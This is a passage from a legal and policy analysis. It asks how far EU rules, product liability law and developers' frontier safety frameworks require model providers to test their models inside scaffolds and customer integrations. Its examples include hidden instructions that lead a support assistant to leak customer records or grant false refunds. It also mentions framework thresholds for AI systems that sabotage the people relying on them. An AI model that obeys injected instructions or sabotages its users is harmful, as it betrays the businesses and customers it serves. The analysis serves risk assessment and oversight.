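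On that view, a test with a scaffold can still be a test of the model. Suppose a provider connects its model to a mock order database to see whether the model obeys instructions hidden in a customer's message. The database is test equipment, and the result is a fact about the model. Whether a shop should let its assistant refund more than €100 without approval is a question about the product, which the firm that built the assistant should answer. Microsoft's argument is a good reason not to make a provider approve other companies' products, but a very weak reason not to make it test the model with tools.

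Microsoft's objection was also stronger against the second draft than against the later versions. Article 55 imposes duties on model providers, but Measure 10.5 would have used licence terms to make some of their customers carry out rigorous tests for the provider's risk assessment, which the Act does not require of them. The third draft removed this problem.

On duplication, Microsoft argued that the Act's high-risk rules already cover system-level risks. They cover some, but integrations A, B and C would not normally be high-risk, so the provider would have no high-risk assessment to duplicate. Even where such an assessment exists, it covers different risks. The maker of a recruitment tool has to check whether the tool treats applicants fairly, but not whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

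Microsoft's April paper asked the drafters to take harmful manipulation off the list of risks that every provider must assess, but its argument better supports keeping it there. Microsoft reasoned that manipulative behaviour is typically associated with features that emerge only once someone integrates the model into a system, which makes it hard to measure at the model level. If so, testing the model alone will miss it. Microsoft concluded that the risk belonged under the system rules, in particular the Act's ban on manipulative techniques. But banning manipulative products doesn't show how readily the model will manipulate people when a developer gives it a memory and a sales target. The final Code kept harmful manipulation on the list.

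Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt make a similar point about the risks of agents in general, and the experiments with different scaffolds support it.

### Cost

Microsoft's strongest practical argument is that a provider has limited staff and computing power, so tests of little value take time away from better ones. It made this argument about many provisions, including those on adequacy assessments, external evaluators and tests in languages that the provider does not claim to support. The argument applies equally to integrations, because a provider with thousands of customers cannot test every system they build.

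None of the three versions required that. The third draft limited the duty to what was necessary and appropriate for the risk, and let a provider stop at a simple but rigorous test if that test ruled the risk out. Similarly, under recital (a) of the final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. This exception helps a provider whose model fails every relevant task even in a strong scaffold with a large budget, but not one whose model has failed only in a chat window, because that result rules out very little.

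Asking licensees to test would have reduced the provider's work but could have increased the total work. The third draft gave 20 business days as a sign of enough time for most tests. If a provider had 300 licensees and each spent that long on one evaluation, together they would spend 6,000 business days. If their systems fell into six groups, with much the same risks within each group, the provider could test one system from each in a total of 120 business days.

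The saving depends on choosing the groups well, and the provider knows less about each system than the company that built it. The provider would probably still test better, because a firm that makes support software is unlikely to employ specialists in cyber offence or biological weapons. The second draft's allowance for "the resources of the licensee" also suggests that its drafters expected some licensees' tests to be weak.

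### Information, and the party best able to prevent harm

A common principle in the economics of law is that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Microsoft could use it to argue that the company that builds a system should manage the risk, because that company controls the system's tools and permissions. Supporters of a broad duty can answer that one change to the model protects every system built on it.

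An invented case shows when each is right. Suppose hidden instructions can make support assistants such as B leak customer data. The provider could train the model to resist such instructions at a cost of €2 million. Alternatively, each company that has built an assistant could restrict its permissions for €5,000. If both measures work equally well, the provider's is cheaper when the number of exposed systems exceeds:

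2,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 400

With 1,000 systems, the builders would have to spend €5 million in total. If there were only 100, the total would be €500,000 and the duty should fall on the builders. Systemic risks can by definition spread at scale, so by this reasoning the duty should often fall on the provider.

The principle does not settle the matter, because the two measures are rarely equally effective. Training may reduce successful attacks without ending them, while an assistant with no access to customer data cannot leak it. The principle also concerns who should prevent a harm, and a different party can look for it. A provider could test for the weakness itself and then tell 100 companies which permission to remove. Providers could therefore have a duty to test integrations even if much of the prevention is left to the builders.

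Someone has to know how many systems are exposed and what they can do. Under Measure 10.12 of the second draft, licensees would have had to share some of what they knew. Microsoft objected that such monitoring raised privacy problems and could conflict with requirements on "highly regulated global customers". Its February paper proposed that model providers instead receive reports from system providers and deployers, investigate those reports and act where appropriate.

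Such reports are useful after release, but they come too late for the assessment that must precede it. A provider that waits for them also depends on its customers noticing a problem and choosing to mention it. The third draft kept logging only as an option, where it was technically, legally and commercially feasible. It also suggested that providers could ask the AI Office to help them get information from licensees.

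The privacy objection is persuasive for only some information. A hospital may have good reason to refuse to share conversations between patients and its assistant. But to design a test, the provider mainly needs to know which tools the model has, what it may do without human approval and how many copies work together. A licence term requiring disclosure of only those facts would have avoided most of the privacy problem. The provider would also have learned about B before release, though not about C unless the people who ran C were its customers.

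## Reasonably foreseeable use and misuse in EU product law

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable", which the Code uses in recital (b), comes from a much older body of law. For decades, European legislators and courts have had to decide how much of other people's behaviour a manufacturer must anticipate. Their cases involve children's tea, brakes and motorcycles, and some raise the same question as integration C, namely what a manufacturer must do about something that a stranger attaches to its product.

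### Intended purpose and misuse in the AI Act

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines *intended purpose* as the use that the provider intends for an AI system, including its context and conditions. The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material all count as evidence of that purpose, so a provider cannot state a narrow purpose in the manual and advertise a wider one.

*Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, under Article 3(13), is use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". Suppose a firm sells a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, and the manual tells recruiters to read every application. Busy recruiters will sometimes invite the top ten without reading any applications. An employer may also connect the tool to software that automatically rejects the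 bottom half. The firm should foresee both, but it probably does not have to foresee a landlord using the scores to choose tenants.

Article 9 applies these definitions to high-risk systems. The maker must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use, then estimate the risks of both that use and foreseeable misuse. It must also evaluate risks that appear in data collected after release, and adopt measures against the risks it has identified. Article 9(3) limits these duties to risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. The testing rules require consistent performance for the intended purpose and do not mention misuse. The recruitment firm must therefore estimate the risk from unread applications, but Article 9 does not expressly require it to test the system with careless recruiters.

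Both definitions refer to AI systems, and Article 9 covers only high-risk ones, so none of these provisions binds a model provider as such. Article 25 also transfers responsibility when someone changes a system's purpose, so a company that puts a general-purpose AI system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. This makes sense where the purpose creates the risk, as in recruitment, but it is less helpful for systemic risks, which may be much the same whatever the customer's purpose.

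### Consumer products

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer products where no more specific EU safety rule does. A product is safe if it presents at most minimal, acceptable risks under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". The manufacturer must analyse the product's risks before sale. Under Article 6, the safety assessment must consider other products that people will foreseeably use with the product, including separate items meant to change or complete how it works. A scaffold changes or completes how a model works, but it is unclear whether the regulation covers software sold on its own.

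The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a handbook on EU product rules, advises manufacturers to look beyond the use they intend and imagine how an average user would treat the product. A maker of professional tools, for example, should allow for amateurs using them. But the guide limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The regulation's definition of a safe product does not mention lawfulness.

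Two decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, both under national tort law, show how a court may decide which misuse a manufacturer must warn against. In 1991 the court held that a maker of sugared children's tea had to warn parents clearly against letting small children suck on the bottle for long periods, which ruins their teeth. The tea was meant for drinking, but parents predictably used the bottle to soothe a child. In *Sniffing* (1981), the court held that a manufacturer did not have to warn against deliberately inhaling a chemical product as a drug.

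The cases differ because the second use was deliberate and unrelated to the product's purpose. Probability alone does not explain the difference, since people were known to inhale chemicals. If courts applied the same reasoning to models, they would exclude much of what the Code focuses on most. A criminal gang that uses a coding agent to break into computers acts unlawfully and outside the agent's purpose, yet the Code requires the provider to match the gang's skill in its tests. Article 3(13) of the AI Act does not require behaviour to be lawful, so it is closer to the Code than the *Blue Guide* is.

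### The new Product Liability Directive

Product safety law imposes duties before sale, while product liability law decides who pays when a product has injured someone. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's first product liability directive, which dates from 1985.

According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the new directive came into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, while products already on the market then remain under the 1985 rules in every member state. A German bill in the Bundestag's records would entirely rewrite the country's 1989 Product Liability Act because so much has to change. Progress in other member states matters too, because an injured person cannot rely on a directive directly against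 a company. If a state is late, its courts must keep applying the old national law, interpreting it in line with the new directive as far as possible.

It was unclear whether the old rules applied to software. They covered movable things, and lawyers argued for years over whether a program was one, or only the disk that carried it. Under the new directive, software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the recitals treat the maker of an AI system as a manufacturer. They do not mention general-purpose models separately. Wagner (2025), in *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0*, expects far-reaching consequences for large language models and refers explicitly to the AI Act's general-purpose category.

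Wagner is puzzled that industry did not visibly resist the new directive. In the 1980s, industry fought for member states' right to cap a manufacturer's total liability, and the directive abolishes that cap. In the same period as the directive, at least one large provider, Microsoft, objected in detail to testing duties in the Code of Practice.

### How a court decides whether a product is defective

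A manufacturer is liable only if its product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding whether a product was defective, a court must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the recitals of the European Union's directive, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. Warnings alone do not make a defective product safe, so a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

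The court must also consider how other products affect the one in question. In the European Parliament's summary, this covers the "reasonably foreseeable effect" of products that people can be expected to use with it, including by connecting them. For integration B, the support assistant, a court could therefore ask how the model behaves both alone and with an order database attached.

These criteria make the liability less strict than the usual label "liability without fault" suggests. Wagner argues that for design faults the test comes down to which precautions a reasonable manufacturer would have taken beforehand. Manufacturers also have a defence for *development risks*, dangers that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That standard is objective, so a manufacturer who hasn't read the relevant research has no defence if the research was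 accessible.

### The component defence

The directive treats a model inside somebody else's system as a component. The maker of the finished product is liable for all its defects, including those that a bought-in component causes. The component's maker is also liable if the component was defective and made the finished product defective. Article 11(1)(f) gives the component's maker a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product, or to instructions that the finished product's maker gave it. The 1985 directive contained the same defence.

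Suppose the software firm behind B adapts its assistant for a company that makes home heating systems. The assistant can now change a boiler's settings. One evening it raises the water temperature to 80°C, and a resident is scalded. Who is liable depends on what went wrong:

- If the model ignored a clear temperature limit in its instructions, and did so far more often than a careful developer would have allowed, the model itself may be defective. The injured person could then claim against the provider as well as the heating company.
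- If the model behaved as well as anyone could expect, but the system let it set any temperature without a fixed upper limit, the fault lies in the design of the finished product. The provider has a defence.
- If both things are true, the resident can claim the full amount from either company.

A component maker still has to consider finished products, because the defence in the second case protects it only against other companies' design faults. Whether the component is itself defective depends on its foreseeable use, which is to be built into another product. Wagner notes that a component can be defective because it is unsuitable for the finished product, even if it works well elsewhere. A provider that markets its model for controlling household equipment would therefore be unwise to test it only in a chat window.

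The provider must also have had some control over the integration. Wagner reads the directive as protecting suppliers whose service someone else builds into a product without their agreement. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. This could protect a provider if an outsider connected its consumer chat service to a boiler through an unofficial interface, but it will rarely protect a provider that sells access to its model so that customers can build products with it.

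The developer of C, the framework that runs fifty copies of a model, would probably not be liable under the directive, because the directive does not apply to free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. If the heating company built C into its product, it would be liable for C's defects.

### Harms that the directive leaves out

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. They can also claim for the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. Pure financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to liability.

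Most of the harms in the running example therefore fall outside it. The theft of a customer database is a data leak, which the recitals expressly distinguish from the destruction of data. A shop that loses money because its assistant grants false refunds suffers a financial loss, and is in any case a business. Either harm might support a claim under a contract or national tort law.

Information is not a product either. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmful health advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. Wagner thinks the same would apply to a smartphone app that gives false information about edible mushrooms. If so, a provider's liability could depend on how its model is integrated. If a model in a chat window recommends a dangerous water temperature, its answer may count as information, but a model that sets the boiler to that temperature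 does more than give advice. No court has yet settled how *Krone* applies to language models.

### The Honda case

The closest precedent for integrations that the maker had no part in comes from a motorcycle accident. *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht bezüglich Fremdzubehörteilen* (Klinger, 1998), a dissertation on the duty to monitor other firms' accessories, describes the accident. A man was riding a Honda Gold Wing on the motorway from Nuremberg to Munich at 140 to 150 km/h in dry weather. At the end of a slightly downhill bend, the motorcycle began to skid and hit the central barrier. Nobody else was involved, and the rider died at the scene.

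The cause was a fairing, a windshield-like cover on the handlebars, which somebody had fitted after the motorcycle was sold. It reduced the front wheel's grip at high speed. Honda had neither made nor sold the fairing. The rider's parents sued, arguing that Honda and its German distributor should have warned riders in time.

German law already required manufacturers to watch how their products performed after sale. In 1940, the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, held an importer liable for taxis with badly designed brakes. The importer couldn't have recognised the fault at the time of sale, but customers' complaints later revealed it. Until the Honda case, however, this duty concerned a manufacturer's own products. Manufacturers had to look at competitors' similar products only to discover dangers they shared with their own.

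In its judgment of 9 December 1986, the Federal Court of Justice extended the duty to accessories from other firms. It held that the accessory's maker was primarily responsible for a safe combination. But the danger arose from the motorcycle and the fairing together, so the motorcycle's maker had a duty as well. Klinger lists three kinds of accessory that a manufacturer must monitor:

- necessary accessories, without which the product cannot be used;
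- accessories that the manufacturer has provided for, for example by building in mounting points;
- accessories in common use.

*Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers* (Schwenzer, 1987) gives the court's test for the third kind. An accessory must be so common that, if it proves incompatible with the product, consumers' habits alone rule out safe use. The manufacturer need not have recommended the accessory or done business with its maker. Schwenzer adds that the duty also fell on Honda's German distributor, because it was the foreign manufacturer's only representative on the German market.

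Monitoring means collecting and evaluating information, such as accident reports and new research. The manufacturer does not have to test every fairing on sale. It may have to examine an accessory only when there is a concrete reason to suspect a danger. If the danger is real, the manufacturer must warn its customers and, in some cases, recall the product.

### Was the court right?

The court drew support from medicines law. A drug maker has to tell patients about interactions with other substances, so it must find out how its drug interacts with medicines that patients commonly take with it, even if those medicines reach the market later. The court treated this rule and a similar one for medical devices as examples of a general principle.

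Klinger finds that step weak because reasoning by analogy is meant to fill gaps in legislation, and Germany's general tort provision is open-ended enough to leave no gap here. Another scholar, Werner Lorenz, considered the medical rules specific to their field. These objections concern the court's reasoning more than its result, because a court could have derived the same duty from general tort law.

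The car industry objected to the result. The commentator Hollmann argued that no vehicle maker could monitor the whole accessory market, and that the judgment shifted liability from the accessory's maker to the maker of the main product. Microsoft's complaint about "all existing and future" deployment scenarios was similar. The court's three categories partly address this objection, because they exclude rare accessories that the manufacturer never provided for. Klinger also accepts a limit where a duty would be impossible to fulfil or economically absurd.

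### Honda's rule applied to models

Any model needs an interface and some software to run it, so a basic scaffold would be a necessary accessory. A provider that designs an interface for tools has provided for the tools that connect through it, such as the database in B. C would fall into the third group if enough people used it.

A provider that followed the Honda rule would watch more integrations than the Code's expected-use minimum covers, but would test fewer. If C were in common use, the provider could not plead ignorance of it, because it had a duty to follow the market. It would not have to test C until something suggested a danger, such as an incident report or a published experiment. Under the expected-use minimum, a provider can be excused for not knowing about C, but not for waiting for a sign of danger before testing it.

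The Code's order makes more sense for systemic risks. A manufacturer that waits for a first sign of danger accepts that a few customers may be hurt before it acts. That may be tolerable for motorcycle fairings, which cause accidents one at a time, but waiting is much harder to justify when a cyberattack could reach thousands of organisations within a day.

The Honda rule is also national law. Wagner notes that the new directive still contains almost no duty to monitor products after sale. The main exception is for software, where a manufacturer that retains control of a product is liable for harm caused by the lack of an update needed for safety. A provider that hosts its model retains that control after release, but one that publishes the model's parameters for download cannot update the downloaded copies.

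### A component without a single purpose

Product law usually starts from a purpose defined by the maker and treats foreseeable misuse as a departure from it. General-purpose models have no comparable starting point. A provider could write a purpose into its usage policy, but a policy that permits almost everything would barely narrow the range of intended uses. The alternative is to treat integration itself as the purpose, which fits the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. But nearly every lawful system would then be an intended use, which does not help a provider decide which systems to examine.

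Makers of physical components have long faced this problem. A steel bolt manufacturer publishes the load each bolt can bear, and the engineer designs the bridge accordingly. The manufacturer does not assess every bridge that might contain its bolts. Supporters of a narrow duty can argue that a model provider should likewise measure the model, publish the results and leave the rest to the builder.

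The comparison with bolts holds only if the component behaves much the same wherever it is installed. A bolt is about as strong in one bridge as in another, but GPT-5.4's score on CORE-Bench nearly doubled in a different scaffold. A provider that wanted to publish something like a load rating would have to state the scaffold, tools and budget it applied to, and measure enough combinations for the rating to be useful. The comparison therefore supports a duty to test some integrations, but not all of them.

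Teichmann proposes that each party assess the risks it can foresee at its own stage. Providers can anticipate general hazards, such as the use of a model to write malicious software, while a hospital is better placed to anticipate that its doctors will rely too heavily on a diagnostic tool. Teichmann also reports Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt's concern that the duty to anticipate misuse burdens developers with downstream applications that are inherently hard to predict.

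This division works well for the hospital but less well for a danger that appears only when a particular kind of scaffold is combined with a particular model. For example, hidden instructions might make a support assistant copy customer records. The provider may not know the scaffold, and the scaffold's developer may know little about the model. What each party can foresee then depends largely on how thoroughly it investigates, so foreseeability alone cannot determine who should investigate.

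Wagner's principle that liability follows control is easier to apply. It makes the system's builder liable for permissions and approval steps, and the provider liable for the model's training. Teichmann uses a similar principle to explain why the Act relaxes some duties for open-source models, whose makers give up control of them. But the Act does not relax those duties for models with systemic risk, where the legislator evidently decided that giving up control should not reduce the duty.

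### Assessing in advance and paying afterwards

A court in a liability case knows which integration caused the harm and asks whether a careful maker would have anticipated that integration. Before release, a provider must choose which of thousands of possible integrations to examine. It can learn from case law that a popular framework would count as foreseeable, but not whether to test that framework before another.

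Liability also gives a provider too little reason to test when much of the harm falls on people who cannot claim. Suppose a €400,000 test would prevent an expected €3 million of harm, of which €300,000 would be injuries and damage to private property and the rest business losses that the directive does not cover. A provider that considered only its liability under the directive would not run the test, because it would save at most €300,000. Contract claims and reputational risk might change the calculation. Article 55 requires an assessment of systemic risks regardless of who bears the loss, and the Commission can enforce it before anyone is hurt.

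The two kinds of duty still affect each other. Complying with safety rules does not prove that a product was free of defects, and Wagner considers the AI Act's standards too soft to settle that question. A provider that met every requirement of the Code could therefore still have to pay for the scalded resident's injuries. Breaching a safety rule makes a product defective only if the rule was meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred.

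The new directive lets courts order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the provider's risk assessment. A document that identifies an integration as dangerous and records that nobody tested it would help a claimant. Some lawyers may therefore advise providers to write down less, but this would offer little protection, because the court would judge the model by what the public was entitled to expect and by the knowledge available at the time, including knowledge the provider chose not to look for.

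## What developers' own frameworks and US state laws require

The largest developers began publishing rules for testing their models before any law required them to. A *frontier safety framework* sets out which dangers a company will look for in its most advanced models, how capable a model must be before the company acts, and which safeguards it will then apply. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require the largest developers to publish and follow such a framework. Much of what those states can hold a company to therefore depends on how the company words its framework. The frameworks also show how much testing developers consider reasonable.

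METR proposed the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023 and now compares the policies companies have written. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists as one shared element an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate a model's full capabilities. A later edition covers twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. In April 2025, Stelling and colleagues compared company documents with the third draft of the Code and found similar statements from at least five companies for most of its measures. They did not treat a similar statement as proof of compliance. Since then, Anthropic has rewritten its policy, Google DeepMind has issued two new versions, and OpenAI has added a second framework for legal purposes.

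### Whose scaffolds the tests must match

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, comes closest to the Code's expected-use minimum. Its evaluators "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding", along with extra computation, so that they also assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model". This wording could cover integration B, the support assistant that a customer builds, because it is not limited to Google's own products. But "seek to" is a weak promise, and evaluators choose the scaffolding according to the threats they have already identified. If none of their scenarios involves a criminal hijacking a customer's assistant, they have no reason to build such an assistant for the test.

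OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) states that tests should approximate everything that the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could get out of the model. Evaluators use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to release the model's parameters, evaluators should also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could. OpenAI's commitment on scaffolds is firmer than Google DeepMind's. It would cover integration C, the framework that runs fifty copies of a model, if C were the best scaffold available for an attack, even if no customer used it.

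The attacker yardstick is less useful for B. The risk there is that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in a customer's message, which depends on how easily the model can be misled as well as on what it can do. A provider that measures only the model's hacking skill won't know whether the model would disclose a shop's customer records.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July, has no rule about scaffolds or tools. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability tests. Earlier versions were more specific. The first, from 2023, set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that figure with a requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, explaining that specific methods can become outdated as research advances.

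That is a good argument against fixing a percentage or a list of techniques, but a poor one for having no rule, because what counts as "best presently-available" changes as research advances. Anthropic may still test with tools despite the gap in its policy. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic deals with legal duties in separate documents. One of these is the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which Anthropic says describes a tiered system for evaluating capabilities.

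Some frameworks also define dangerous capability levels partly by what a model can do with tools. A "tool-augmented model" can meet OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels of concern, if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. The Critical level for biology includes a model that can complete the whole process of making a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment. A company therefore cannot tell whether a model has reached either level by testing it only in a chat window. OpenAI's biology tests already cover some tool use, such as whether a system can order precursor materials over the internet.

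One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them. It depends partly on whether people rely heavily on the systems and give them extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could therefore cross the threshold without becoming more capable, if customers gave it more access. Anthropic expects this to happen first inside AI companies, and possibly later in governments and other high-stakes settings. To apply the threshold there, Anthropic would need to know about other organisations' integrations.

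Microsoft's February 2025 framework describes testing a model with several agents working together, or with the tools that most improve its performance. That same month, Microsoft urged the German government to limit the Code to the model layer. The two positions are compatible if testing it with tools counts as a way of measuring the model.

The other companies' frameworks matter partly because xAI signed the Code's safety chapter and Meta did not. Meta's own framework is an obvious starting point for showing compliance in another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code with version 1.1 of Meta's framework, dated 14 July 2025, and xAI's framework, dated 20 August 2025.

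### Allowing for better scaffolds

A test result covers only the scaffolds that existed at the time of the test. The three companies differ in how they allow for later improvements and in what prompts them to reassess a model.

| Framework | Allowance for later improvement | What leads to a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | An "alert threshold", meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level | A new frontier model, or a later version whose added capability could undermine the case for accepting the risk |
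| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | Treats any single result as a lower bound | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent, a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model, or an unexpectedly large gain from an update |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No fixed allowance | A Risk Report every three to six months, with an earlier analysis for a significantly more capable model |

Google DeepMind's alert threshold is the clearest of these mechanisms. It should flag a model that may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Take the earlier worked case, in which a provider needs stronger safeguards at 30% and its model scores 20%. Suppose better scaffolds add 2 points a month and the next assessment is six months away. By then the model could score

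20% + (6 × 2) = 32%

The alert threshold would have to be 18% (30 − 12) to give enough warning, and the model would already have passed it. With an assessment every three months, the threshold could be 24%. The framework allows evaluators to test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up, but gives no figure for either.

Google DeepMind also acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than it does when assessing the risk, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for the use of models to speed up AI research, where it does not expect other groups to try significantly harder than Google itself. For that risk, it may rely on evidence of its own progress. This is plausible for a company whose business is AI research, but the reasoning would not work for cyber offence, where criminals have their own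 motives and methods.

Anthropic's policy once set a numerical margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer" in the 2023 version. The buffer was meant to keep a model that passed its tests well below the level of concern if its effective compute (which counts better training methods as well as more computation) grew further. The policy required new tests after a fourfold increase. A developer that waited until then would have had a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 left for everything else, including better scaffolds. Even an enhancement far weaker than most of those that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would have used that up.

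Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer because it could not measure the distance reliably. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, since its techniques could not give confident predictions. It relied on observations and rough forecasts. This uncertainty is a fair reason to distrust a precise buffer, but it is also a reason for a wider margin. The Code requires a provider to have some margin even when it cannot calculate one well.

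### What happens when a new integration appears

Suppose C appears six weeks after a model's release and, without changing the model, makes it much better at attacking computer networks. The explicit triggers for a full assessment in Google DeepMind's framework would not apply, because they concern new models and later versions of existing ones. The company would have to notice C through its post-market monitoring and decide to run more tests.

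OpenAI's list is broader. It includes "significant new features" and the start of fine-tuning, both of which can change what a model does in use without a new model generation. But the list covers only OpenAI's own deployments, so it leaves out a framework built by an unrelated third party. C would instead fall under OpenAI's general promise to watch for changes in elicitation techniques and reassess the evaluations "as needed".

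Under Anthropic's policy, nothing about C would require an immediate analysis, but the next Risk Report would be due within six months of the last one and would have to cover every publicly deployed model. A fixed date has an advantage over a trigger because it applies even if no one at the company has noticed C. However, the report's writers might still not consider C, and six months is a long time if criminals are already using it.

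OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May to explain how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU Code, uses wording that could narrow the duty (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI will update its Model Report if, for example, a model's use "or integrations into OpenAI's systems" materially increase risk. The Code's own update rule covers material changes in integrations generally. OpenAI's wording is only an example, and the framework separately allows lighter tests when OpenAI has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has changed. Still, an employee who used the sentence as a checklist would check the coding agent (integration A) and might never consider integration B.

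A similar problem affects safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, one way OpenAI can argue that a misaligned model is safe is to show that the system's design and restricted permissions leave the model unable to cause harm. OpenAI can make that argument for a product it controls, but for a customer's system it would need to know which permissions the customer has granted.

### What system cards from 2026 show

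Developers report their test results in *system cards*, which they publish when they release a model. Recent cards contain clear evidence that a model's surroundings affect the developers' conclusions.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra can discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", without a person guiding each step. This finding applies to the model combined with those tools and that access. A customer who gives Astra only a product catalogue has not supplied them, but one who gives it a command line and network access may have supplied most of them.

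OpenAI responded partly by controlling access. It planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first, then expand defensive use through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Vetting makes it easier to exclude some integrations in the Code's sense. But OpenAI also describes Astra as the most capable model it has broadly deployed, so it cannot rely on knowing every user for most of the model's abilities.

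On 29 September, less than four weeks after the release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", its own always-on agents powered by the model. OpenAI describes dots as built on existing model and agent capabilities. Because dots followed the model so quickly, they were very probably already planned when it was released. If so, they were part of the expected use context for the pre-release assessment under the Code. The date of the appendix does not show whether OpenAI met that standard, because the company may have tested dots well before publishing anything about them.

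Cards are also becoming more informative about budgets. For the preview of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI replaced single scores with a curve showing how performance changes with reasoning effort, which is how much thinking a model does on a problem. Readers can see from the curve whether performance is still rising at the highest setting, which they could not tell from a single score. The curve does not replace testing with another scaffold, because more thinking does not give a model a missing tool.

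OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. The family includes the flagship, Sol, and the fastest and cheapest model, Luna. Including the cheaper models matters for integrations such as C, because people may be able to afford to run fifty copies of a cheap model but not of the best one. A provider that examined only its flagship could miss the model people are most likely to run in large groups.

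The version a developer tests can also differ from the version in a product. On 6 August OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 into ChatGPT, while ChatGPT Work and the coding product Codex kept the July versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) update labels each version by its release month. Without such labels, a reader might see a safety result for the August version in a chat product and a coding result for the July version in an agent, and wrongly conclude that OpenAI had tested the same version in both.

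A model's test results depend partly on which safeguards are running. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable also has classifiers (separate programs that detect dangerous requests and answers). Mythos's results are therefore the better guide to what an attacker could do after getting past the classifiers, while Fable's are the better guide to an ordinary customer's product. A provider needs both sets of results, since the Code's wide definition of a model covers both versions.

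The cyber evaluations in Anthropic's card for the two models include ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed the earlier Claude Opus 5 on almost all the card's cyber evaluations. External testing by METR was consistent with Anthropic's wider assessment. The cyber evaluations bear mainly on the misuse minimum, because they concern a model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. A provider would need a different test to find out whether the same model, used in a shop's support assistant, could be turned against the shop.

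Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations. Tests with realistic tools can therefore reveal how a model behaves as well as how skilled it is, which is another reason to run them.

For Opus 5, released on 24 July, Anthropic relied partly on comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had assessed as very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. This comparison is a sensible way to save effort, but Opus 5 also improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in agentic coding, computer use and long office tasks, the areas where scaffolds and tools matter most. A comparison of overall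 capability is safer if evaluators repeat it in more than one scaffold, because the ranking of two models can change with the scaffold.

The frameworks alone do not ensure good elicitation. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It had disclosed this in an internal report, but outsiders know about it only because Anthropic chose to publish it. Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, which may have been right, but the evaluations could not confirm it.

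### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois law largely follows the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), so a developer can treat most of the duties together.

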